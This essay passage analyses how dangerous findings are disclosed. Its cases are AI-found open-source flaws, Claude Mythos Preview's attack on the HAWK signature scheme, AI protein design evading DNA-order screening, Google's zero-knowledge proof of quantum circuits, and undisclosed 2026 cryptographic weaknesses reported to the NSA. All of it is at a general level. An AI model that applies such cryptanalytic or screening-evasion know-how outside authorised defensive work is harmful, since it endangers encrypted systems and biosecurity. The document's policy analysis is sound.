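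Many open-source developers can't fix flaws as quickly as they are reported. When Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source software in October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. By November the total was 37,966, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also discusses the figure of 217. Comparing 217 with the full total is unfair to the developers, because most of the candidates had not passed human review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a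 later count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight.

VulnCheck also counted about 1,654 duplicates. Other people may have rediscovered these flaws, but Anthropic's own scans could have found the same flaw twice, so the count is not a reliable basis for calculating *r*.

A deadline works only if the developers can keep up. A volunteer project that can fix ten flaws a month might receive 30 reports at once. A 90-day deadline would give it time to fix them all, but a 30-day deadline would make 20 of them public before they were fixed. If 30 new reports arrived every month, the backlog would grow by 20 a month and the project would eventually miss any fixed deadline. Anthropic says it agrees a sustainable pace with developers before it sends a large batch. That is considerate, but the deadline period starts only when somebody reports a flaw,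 so flaws waiting in Anthropic's own queue have no deadline. If Anthropic published the length of that queue and the age of its oldest entries, outsiders could see how long it holds flaws before reporting them.

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust. The American government has tried to help with a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports experts saying that the programme's promises were overblown, although it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

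### HAWK, a scheme nobody was using

The case for an embargo is weakest when there are no users to protect. HAWK, for example, is a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. In 2026 it was one of nine candidates in the third round of a contest held by NIST, the US standards agency, and no product relied on it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK hides a secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry of the lattice that nobody had exploited, which roughly halves the scheme's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a target, the expected work fell from 2<sup>64</sup>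 to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, about 67 million times less. The versions proposed for real use remained impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in full, with code, on July 28. The Hacker News reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had confirmed the attack and concluded that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that efficiency was the only reason to prefer HAWK to its rivals.

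Anthropic could have defended publishing in June without an embargo. Attackers had no system to target, and NIST publishes its candidates so that people will look for weaknesses before anyone depends on them. Delay also had drawbacks, because other researchers were still spending time on the scheme, and a standards body that doesn't know of an attack may choose the wrong candidate.

Rediscovery also seemed likely. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a symmetry of this kind would weaken HAWK, but they had not found one that worked. Green notes that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, although anyone who had heard of Anthropic's success would have known the search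 was worthwhile.

The weeks of private notice were still useful for checking the result. Anthropic's researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and the HAWK team helped verify the attack. A mistaken announcement could have led people to abandon a sound scheme. When a result puts nobody at risk, a short delay for checking is reasonable, but the discoverers should base its length on how long the check takes.

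Anthropic pointed out that the harder decision would come when a model found an attack on encryption already in use. Each of these arguments for speed is weaker in that case, and the weeks of notice would have to allow time to replace the encryption as well as check the mathematics.

### When nobody can fix the weakness

If no fix is coming, *t* has no limit and the chance of rediscovery keeps rising towards certainty. The chance that somebody else has found the result reaches one half after about seven years at *r* = 0.1, and after about four months at *r* = 2. Secrecy can then only delay the result's spread, so the people keeping the secret should be able to say what they want the time for, such as developing a vaccine or improving the screening of DNA orders. If nobody is working on a defence, secrecy does little more than postpone the harm, though a seven-year delay is still worth something.

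When a danger can't be fixed, a deadline also serves no purpose as a threat, because there is no vendor to embarrass into writing a patch. Publishing on schedule would put the public at risk over a failure that nobody could have prevented. A review date, of the kind a closed panel should set, suits such results better. The result then stays secret unless someone gives a reason to publish it, whereas computer security usually makes a flaw public unless someone gives a reason for delay. The reviewers should therefore have no interest in keeping the secret.

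Some dangers fall between these extremes. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, because vendors can't replace the world's processors with a software update. The possible defences were partial and required many companies to work together. Much of biology is more like this than like a router flaw, and it can be harder to decide whom to tell. A researcher who finds a processor flaw knows which companies to contact, but a biologist worried about a pathogen may have to choose among dozens of health ministries and vaccine makers, any of which could leak the information.

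When an information hazard is a general idea, there is often nobody to notify and nothing to repair, so delaying disclosure helps only while few people know the idea.

### Redaction

When a delay would have to last too long, the holders can publish a version with the dangerous parts removed. Redaction works best when the readers who need the warning don't need the details. It works badly when they need both, as with the H5N1 papers, where scientists monitoring wild viruses needed the details that the board wanted to cut.

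In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a short, redacted notice of each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor (Willis, 2025). The notice names the vendor and the product, and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Companies that build the product into their own can then prepare for a patch. Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025). How much the notice helps attackers depends on the product. Attackers constantly search the leading web browsers for flaws, so they learn nothing from hearing that one of them has a flaw, but a notice about an obscure program gives them a reason to start looking there.

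People who redact their own work tend to misjudge how much the remaining text gives away, since they can't read it without remembering what they cut. They can ask a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the full version to reconstruct the missing part. If the colleague manages it in an afternoon, the redaction offers little protection. A capable AI model could attempt the same reconstruction, preferably on the writers' own computers so that no one else receives a copy of the text.

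Redaction also makes a claim harder to check, as the botulinum toxin case showed, so a redacted paper needs a way for qualified people to see the withheld parts.

### Tiered access to a screening weakness

Tiered access provides that route by giving different groups different amounts of a result. One example is a 2025 paper in *Science* by Microsoft researchers and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The team found that AI protein design tools could rewrite some dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. They told screening companies and the authorities in confidence, and spent months helping to write a patch before they published. The patched software caught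 on average about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work.

They didn't publish everything because of the last few percent. The paper describes the weakness and the repair in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code, sorted by hazard into tiers. Researchers can apply for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant and the purpose are legitimate, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The arrangement provides for lowering the restrictions if the danger fades and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

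This solves the practical problem that prevented restricted access to the H5N1 papers. Wittmann and colleagues had the system in place when their paper appeared, and the journal accepted it as a substitute for the usual open data. Their task was also easier because their main audience was a fairly small industry they were already working with, whereas the H5N1 details might have been useful to health officials anywhere in the world.

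The committee's rules matter most for critics. An applicant who suspects that the paper exaggerates the danger may look more like a troublemaker than one who wants the data to improve screening software. Checking the paper's claims should count as a legitimate use in itself. Applicants without a university or company affiliation will also find it harder to prove who they are, although some of the best security researchers work alone. If the committee published the number of applications and refusals, with broad categories of reasons, outsiders could see whether it was turning critics away without seeing any of the data.

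Tiered access doesn't remove the risk of leaks. Each approved user adds to it, much as each extra reviewer does, and no one can retrieve a file once it is online, even if the user signed a promise not to share it. The holders can sometimes reduce this risk by running a researcher's test on their own computers and sending back only the results.

### Hash commitments

A researcher who holds back a result risks losing the credit if someone else publishes first. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke dealt with this by printing the string "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that it was an anagram of the Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. Nobody could easily have worked out the law from the letters, but the solution showed that he had known it in 1676.

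A hash commitment does the same job more reliably. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, such as a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the text changes the fingerprint completely. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The researcher posts the fingerprint somewhere public that records the date. When it is safe to publish, she releases the text, and anyone can run the function on it to confirm that the fingerprints match.

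An attacker who suspects that her secret is one of a million short sentences can use a computer to calculate all million fingerprints in about a second and compare them with hers. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint. With 128 random bits, each sentence has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible strings, too many to try.

The fingerprint proves only that a researcher had a particular text by a particular date. Nobody can tell whether the text is nonsense until she reveals it. She could also post fingerprints of ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask how many she has posted. But posting a fingerprint does remove one bad reason for rushing to publish, and it has uses beyond establishing credit. Reviewers can post fingerprints of their verdicts before they hear each other's, which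 keeps their errors more independent. A company can post the fingerprint of an unredacted safety report, so that an auditor who sees the report a year later can check that nobody has altered it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that feel identical. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ in colour, without telling him which is which. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped. If the balls really were the same colour she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

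$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

After 20 correct answers Bob can be almost certain that the balls differ, and he still doesn't know which one is red.

Google Quantum AI used a proof of this kind in March 2026, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush and colleagues, 2026). Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic curves for signatures that today's computers can't forge but a large enough quantum computer could. The team had designed quantum circuits for this attack that were much smaller than earlier ones. They published estimates of the quantum computer it would need but withheld the circuits because they thought the weakness was hard to fix. They also recognised that estimates without supporting data might look unscientific, especially to sceptical cryptocurrency users.

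Most of the attack consists of repeatedly adding two points on the curve, so the team proved that they had a circuit of a stated size that does this addition correctly on most inputs. They used a program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a calculation on secret data and produces a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

Readers disagreed about whether withholding the circuits and publishing a proof was responsible or just good publicity. Simon (2026) asked on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, whether anyone had independently reviewed the claim. Marin Ivezic replied that the proof was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review for this type of claim. Jeffrey Burdges saw no reason to withhold the circuits, since a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce them.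 He called the proof "a cute way to generate buzz" while the team finished other papers.

A problem with Ivezic's argument soon appeared. About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited mistakes in Google's proof-generating code to produce a proof that it had an even better circuit. It had no such circuit, as *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But the episode shows that anyone checking such a proof has to trust the program as well as the mathematics. Outsiders found the mistakes because they could read the program.

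Burdges was largely right about reproduction. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had openly reproduced and improved the circuits by early June. Google's announcement may have helped them, because the proof hid the design but showed experts that a circuit of that size existed. This is the kind of idea hazard that Bostrom described for the first nuclear bomb.

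Withholding the circuits therefore gained about two months. Moving cryptocurrencies to safer signatures takes years, and no quantum computer was close to being able to run the attack, so the delay protected hardly anyone. The secrecy also did little harm, because owners of cryptocurrency mainly needed to know how soon they should move, and they could get that from the published estimates.

A zero-knowledge proof shows only that a claim is true. People who accept Google's proof can still disagree about when someone will build a large enough quantum computer and whether Google was right to keep the circuits secret. The method also works only for claims that a computer can check. No program can confirm that a modified virus would spread between people, so a biologist who claims this still has to show somebody the evidence.

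## What outsiders can ask when the details are withheld

Most people who hear that something is dangerous never see the evidence, and many couldn't judge the mathematics or the virology if they did. They still have to decide whether to believe the warning and whether to spend money responding to it. Almost everyone who uses the internet was in this position in December 2026, because the American government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption but didn't say which encryption.

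### How far a warning should move belief

A warning is worth more if its source seldom raises false alarms. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real. She then hears a warning from a source that warns in 90 percent of true cases and 10 percent of false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+0.95\times 0.1}=0.32.$$

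If the source warns in 40 percent of false cases, the same calculation gives only 11 percent.

Both sources catch real dangers equally often, so an outsider can't tell them apart by their correct warnings. She needs to know how often each one warned when nothing was wrong. If nobody has kept that record, she can look at incentives. An official who is blamed for missed disasters but never for false alarms has a reason to warn too often. A company that sells powerful AI may not mind people thinking its models can break codes.

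A second warning from an equally good source raises the probability from 32 to 81 percent, but only if that source reached its view independently. If it is just repeating the first source, the probability stays at 32 percent, no matter how many others repeat it too.

She doesn't have to be convinced before she acts. A precaution that would completely prevent the harm is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss. At 11 percent, she should take a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss, but not one that costs a fifth. At 32 percent, one that costs a fifth is also worth taking.

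### Self-sealing claims

A claim of danger is self-sealing if people cite the supposed danger as the reason to refuse a check that could disprove it. The botulinum toxin case came close to being self-sealing, because withholding the sequence made it harder for others to discover that existing antitoxins worked.

A claim whose details are too dangerous to share may still be true, as with a real weapon design. Outsiders can't dismiss it just because they can't check it, but they can look at how the people making it behave. Honest claimants withhold only the dangerous details, let someone they don't control examine those details, and leave the rest open to argument. They can say what evidence would change their minds, and they don't treat every objection as proof that the critic hasn't been briefed. They also act as if the claim were true when doing so is against their interests.

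Refusing every check is evidence against a claim. Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 32 percent chance of being true and asks its holders to show the details to one discreet, independent expert. If holders of true claims refuse this 20 percent of the time and holders of false ones refuse 60 percent of the time, a refusal should lower her estimate to 14 percent. But if she asks them to publish everything, both kinds of holder will refuse, and she learns nothing. Outsiders who want to expose a self-sealing claim should ask for something that an honest holder could grant.

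### The lattice results of November 2026

Much of the confusion over encryption came from mixing up two sets of findings. The first concerned lattice cryptography, the family that includes HAWK and two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, and organisations are gradually adopting them in place of older methods such as RSA and elliptic curves.

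The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose and respond to advances in code-breaking. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers on November 16. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's website listed 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. The site didn't explain how the group would choose what to review or whether it had any formal authority.

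The public heard about the group before its verdict was published. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, pointed people to the group's website, where a statement was marked "Forthcoming". Rumours of a breakthrough were already circulating, including one that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could expose messages protected by RSA. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to announce anything.

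Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes the irony that a group formed to give measured guidance had fed the speculation, because people took the existence of coordination as a sign of catastrophe. Promising a statement on a website reveals to everyone that there is a secret, so the group could have avoided some of the speculation by launching months earlier, when it had nothing to review, or by publishing the website and the assessment on the same day.

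On November 30 Anthropic published the results and CIRG published its assessment. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Against the NIST standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. One reason is that the algorithm's advantage appears as each component of the lattice gets larger, whereas the standards add security by using more components of the same size.

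CIRG expected others to improve the attack but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the systems they use now. This closed review worked well for outsiders because they had to trust the reviewers for only two weeks before getting the mathematics and an assessment of it together.

### What officials and companies confirmed

The second set of findings is still secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the American government's own, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It said that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". It told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and warned that adversaries were already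 collecting encrypted messages to read later.

The same day, the NSA issued a milder statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Neither announcement named an algorithm. Robinson (2026) reports in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* that the news agency Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two announcements and got no reply when it asked. Robinson suggests that a threat can be serious for secrets that must last many years without being immediate or widespread. This explanation is sensible, but the agencies should have given it themselves.

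Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice to move quickly in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support doesn't amount to eight more warnings, because the short statement gives no sign that all eight had examined the findings. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

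On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seems to refer only to the published lattice work. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, but it didn't say whether the private findings were the reason.

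Anthropic and OpenAI finally distinguished the two sets of findings in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

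In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe this as part of a coordinated effort with the administration to calm people. An American official told them that bank accounts were not being drained and that nobody needed to hoard food.

The companies also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This is better evidence of what they believe than the reassuring language, because hurrying is expensive and a company has little reason to do it for show. It suggests they think the weaknesses are real and will matter within years, though probably not within days.

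Two laboratories finding weaknesses separately makes it more likely that a third will. But the statement leaves open whether they found the same ones, and without the dates outsiders can't estimate how often weaknesses are independently rediscovered. They also can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could make that possible later, at almost no risk, by posting hash commitments to their dated reports now.

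### What experts inferred

With no official list of affected algorithms, experts tried to work one out from the advice. The NSA's guidance told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, including several elliptic curves. On the evening of December 2, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries for the programming language Go, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves, including P-256, protect a great deal of internet traffic. He thought that RSA and a larger curve might work as a stopgap.

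The lists could have an innocent explanation. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. He too found something odd in the guidance, however. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that none of the flagged algorithms was approved for national security systems anyway. The agency might therefore have given much the same lists in an ordinary year.

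Other hints supported Valsorda's reading. Soghoian reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. According to Robinson (2026), in *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035*, Google announced on December 3 that from March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by the authorities that certify websites. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, wrote that by December 5 the rumours had gone "from vague to specific".

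These hints aren't independent. Schneier's source and Google's engineers may have heard the same briefing, and everyone who wrote after Valsorda could have read him. Google's decision is the strongest hint because it will force some websites to replace their certificates, but a cautious company might make the same decision based on the public warning alone.

"Broken" could mean several things when applied to P-256, and Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. An attack on P-256 should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if somebody found an attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps, because it would be 268 million times faster, but it would still be far too slow to use. With an attack that took 2<sup>60</sup> steps, well-funded attackers could read people's messages. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026)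 answers the question of how badly the curve is broken with "No idea".

Some of the hints contradicted each other. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, presents this alongside Valsorda's reading. In its guidance, the NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. An administrator who had read all three wouldn't know whether switching to a larger RSA key would help.

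Public guessing can also help attackers decide where to look. It probably did little harm here, since professional codebreakers already study the most widely used curve. It would have been riskier if the guesses had pointed to an obscure algorithm.

### What reporters heard about the NSA

Everything known about the NSA's attempts to restrict this research comes from reporters, who mostly relied on unnamed sources. On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

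Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds details from two unnamed people. They said that Google had also paused, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's pause dated from October. They described three proposals: people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in it, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

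*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave the most ambitious description of the effort, comparing it to "a secret regulatory regime". By December 8 the agency was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Several outlets reported a pause, but they may have relied on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine how such work happens and "who sees what when". His statement makes it hard to believe that the government only gave advice, but it doesn't confirm the proposals for clearances or a first look.

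### Should the government decide?

The government has a good reason to be involved. A company can't tell which military systems depend on a weak algorithm or which foreign agencies have been storing messages. The NSA knows more about both than any company does, and if it hears of an attack early, it can protect the most sensitive systems first. Altman is reasonable to defer to the government on this point. If a laboratory ignored the government's advice and published an attack on encryption that is still in use, that would be a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

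But the NSA also listens to other countries' communications, and a weakness that endangers American banks may help it listen. If the agency saw every finding first, it would have time to warn people and time to exploit the weakness. It may use that time well, but outsiders couldn't tell if it didn't.

The United States handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When a government agency discovers a security flaw, a board from several departments weighs the benefit of exploiting it against the danger of leaving it unrepaired. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and the board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

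Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It also deals with flaws the government finds, whereas companies found these weaknesses. He suggests the NSA may have known about them for years and exploited them. If so, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration. He has no evidence that the agency knew, and says only people with access to classified information could tell. In 2014 Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in popular encryption software. The agency denied it, and most people had no way to decide whom to believe.

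Knodel argues that people should have waited for the disclosure instead of speculating, and that journalists should trust independent cryptographers, standards bodies and the established ways of disclosing flaws. "Sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate", she writes. She was right about the lattice results, because anyone who ignored the rumours for a few days lost nothing and then got a full account. Her argument applies less well to the secret findings, because nobody has said when, or whether, the public will hear more about them.

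Soghoian argues that silence causes panic. As he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing their access if they speak, so the public must rely on "breadcrumbs". A panicked upgrade will cost more than a planned one and may bring down important systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, likewise blames the lack of details for an "information vacuum" that people filled with fears about banks and large parts of the internet.

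Silence was surely part of the problem, but it's hard to say how much. The rumours began before the government had announced anything. Bitcoin fell sharply that week. It depends on elliptic curves, and if the weakness is there, saying so might have made it fall further. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway. More people might have followed that advice without panicking if the first official announcements had been as clear as the companies' statement three days later.

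Soghoian makes a stronger point when he says that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a lead in AI models means a similar lead in code-breaking, the pause has used up about two thirds of it. The older federal deadlines for moving important systems to post-quantum cryptography fall in 2030 and 2031, so secrecy is unlikely to last until everyone is safe.

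Even a few months of secrecy can be useful, as it is for ordinary software flaws, so Soghoian's argument counts more against pausing research than against withholding a finished attack. Withholding the attack keeps it from people who couldn't have found it themselves, while defenders can still move to safer methods. A pause also keeps defenders from learning which of those methods will last. CIRG had asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A laboratory that has paused its research has nothing new to share, and foreign laboratories will continue theirs.

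The clearances could do further damage. Many good cryptographers aren't American, and one of Reuters's sources said some could lose access to their own work if it were classified. The government last tried to control encryption on this scale in the 1990s, and eventually failed.

### What outsiders may reasonably ask for

Outsiders can't reasonably demand the attack itself. They can ask for several things that give away much less, though none of them is free.

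Outsiders can first ask for an acknowledgement that somebody is withholding something. An acknowledgement attracts attackers and starts rumours, so for an obscure weakness that nobody suspects, it may be wiser to tell only the people who can fix it. Once rumours are circulating, most of that harm has happened and an acknowledgement does more good. Whoever gives it should also say what the secret is not about. If the agencies had added on December 2 that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers, they would have prevented days of confusion without helping an attacker.

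Outsiders should also hear who checked the claim and how much those people saw. Naming reviewers exposes them to reporters, hackers and foreign spies. If that is too dangerous, those withholding the details can instead give the number of reviewers, their fields and their employers. The companies said they worked closely with the government on the secret findings, but they didn't say whether any cryptographer outside the government and the companies involved had confirmed them.

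The most useful request outsiders can make is for advice on what to do now. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, of which 300 use a weak algorithm, and has time to replace 300 before attacks begin. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can replace all 300 vulnerable systems. If it chooses at random, it will replace about 90 of them. But this advice can also reveal the most, because attackers can read it and work out which algorithm worried its writers, as Valsorda tried to do.

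The holders can avoid revealing which algorithm is affected by giving advice that would make sense for several reasons. The NSA's six recommended actions begin with the fastest and broadest fixes, such as listing where an organisation uses cryptography and turning on post-quantum settings where they exist. An organisation can take these steps without knowing the secret, and needed to take them anyway. But when many people are already guessing which algorithm is affected, hiding its name protects very little and leaves the bank replacing the wrong systems. The holders should then consider naming the algorithm while still withholding the method.

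People who withhold details should also give their reason in general terms. At a minimum, they can say whether they are protecting the public, a commercial advantage or an intelligence operation, although an agency will rarely admit to the last. Saying roughly what an attack would require helps even more, because an attack that a government could carry out within a year calls for a different response from one that a student could carry out with a laptop. This also helps attackers judge whether the attack is worth pursuing, but a broad range tells them less than an exact figure.

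Setting a review date has few drawbacks, because the holders can still decide to keep the secret. It does take up experts' time, and people may expect an announcement on the day. For the encryption findings, July 2027 would be a natural choice, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems by then and Chrome's change will have taken effect. The reviewers might then release the names of the algorithms but withhold the methods until slower organisations have caught up.

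Appeals are most valuable to people whom the secrecy harms directly, such as a foreign mathematician who has lost access to her own work. They also take up experts' time, let more people see the details, and attract some hopeless cases. An appeal will rarely change anything unless someone other than the body that imposed the restriction hears it. If the NSA's proposals become rules, a board like the one that runs the Vulnerabilities Equities Process could hear appeals, provided that the NSA doesn't run its secretariat and some members come from outside the intelligence agencies. Soghoian also wants people from outside the security agencies to take part in decisions about whether to keep a vulnerability secret.

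Last, outsiders can ask the holders to let one critic with no stake in the answer examine the evidence. The outsider who heard a warning earlier gave it a 32 percent chance of being true. If the critic would confirm 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, a confirmation raises her estimate to 81 percent. If the holders instead choose a friendly reviewer who would confirm as many true claims but 60 percent of false ones, a confirmation raises it to only 42 percent. The friendly reviewer is just as likely to leak the secret, so the holders gain much less credibility for the same risk.

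A security clearance makes it harder for a critic to stay independent, because the agency that grants the clearance can usually take it away. A critic who depends on the NSA for access will hesitate to say that the NSA is exaggerating, or that it is hiding a weakness for its own use. One solution is to let a scientific body pick the critic and limit the agency to checking whether that person can keep a secret. If the agency refused someone, it would have to give the scientific body its reasons, and it could not withdraw the clearance over a verdict it disliked.
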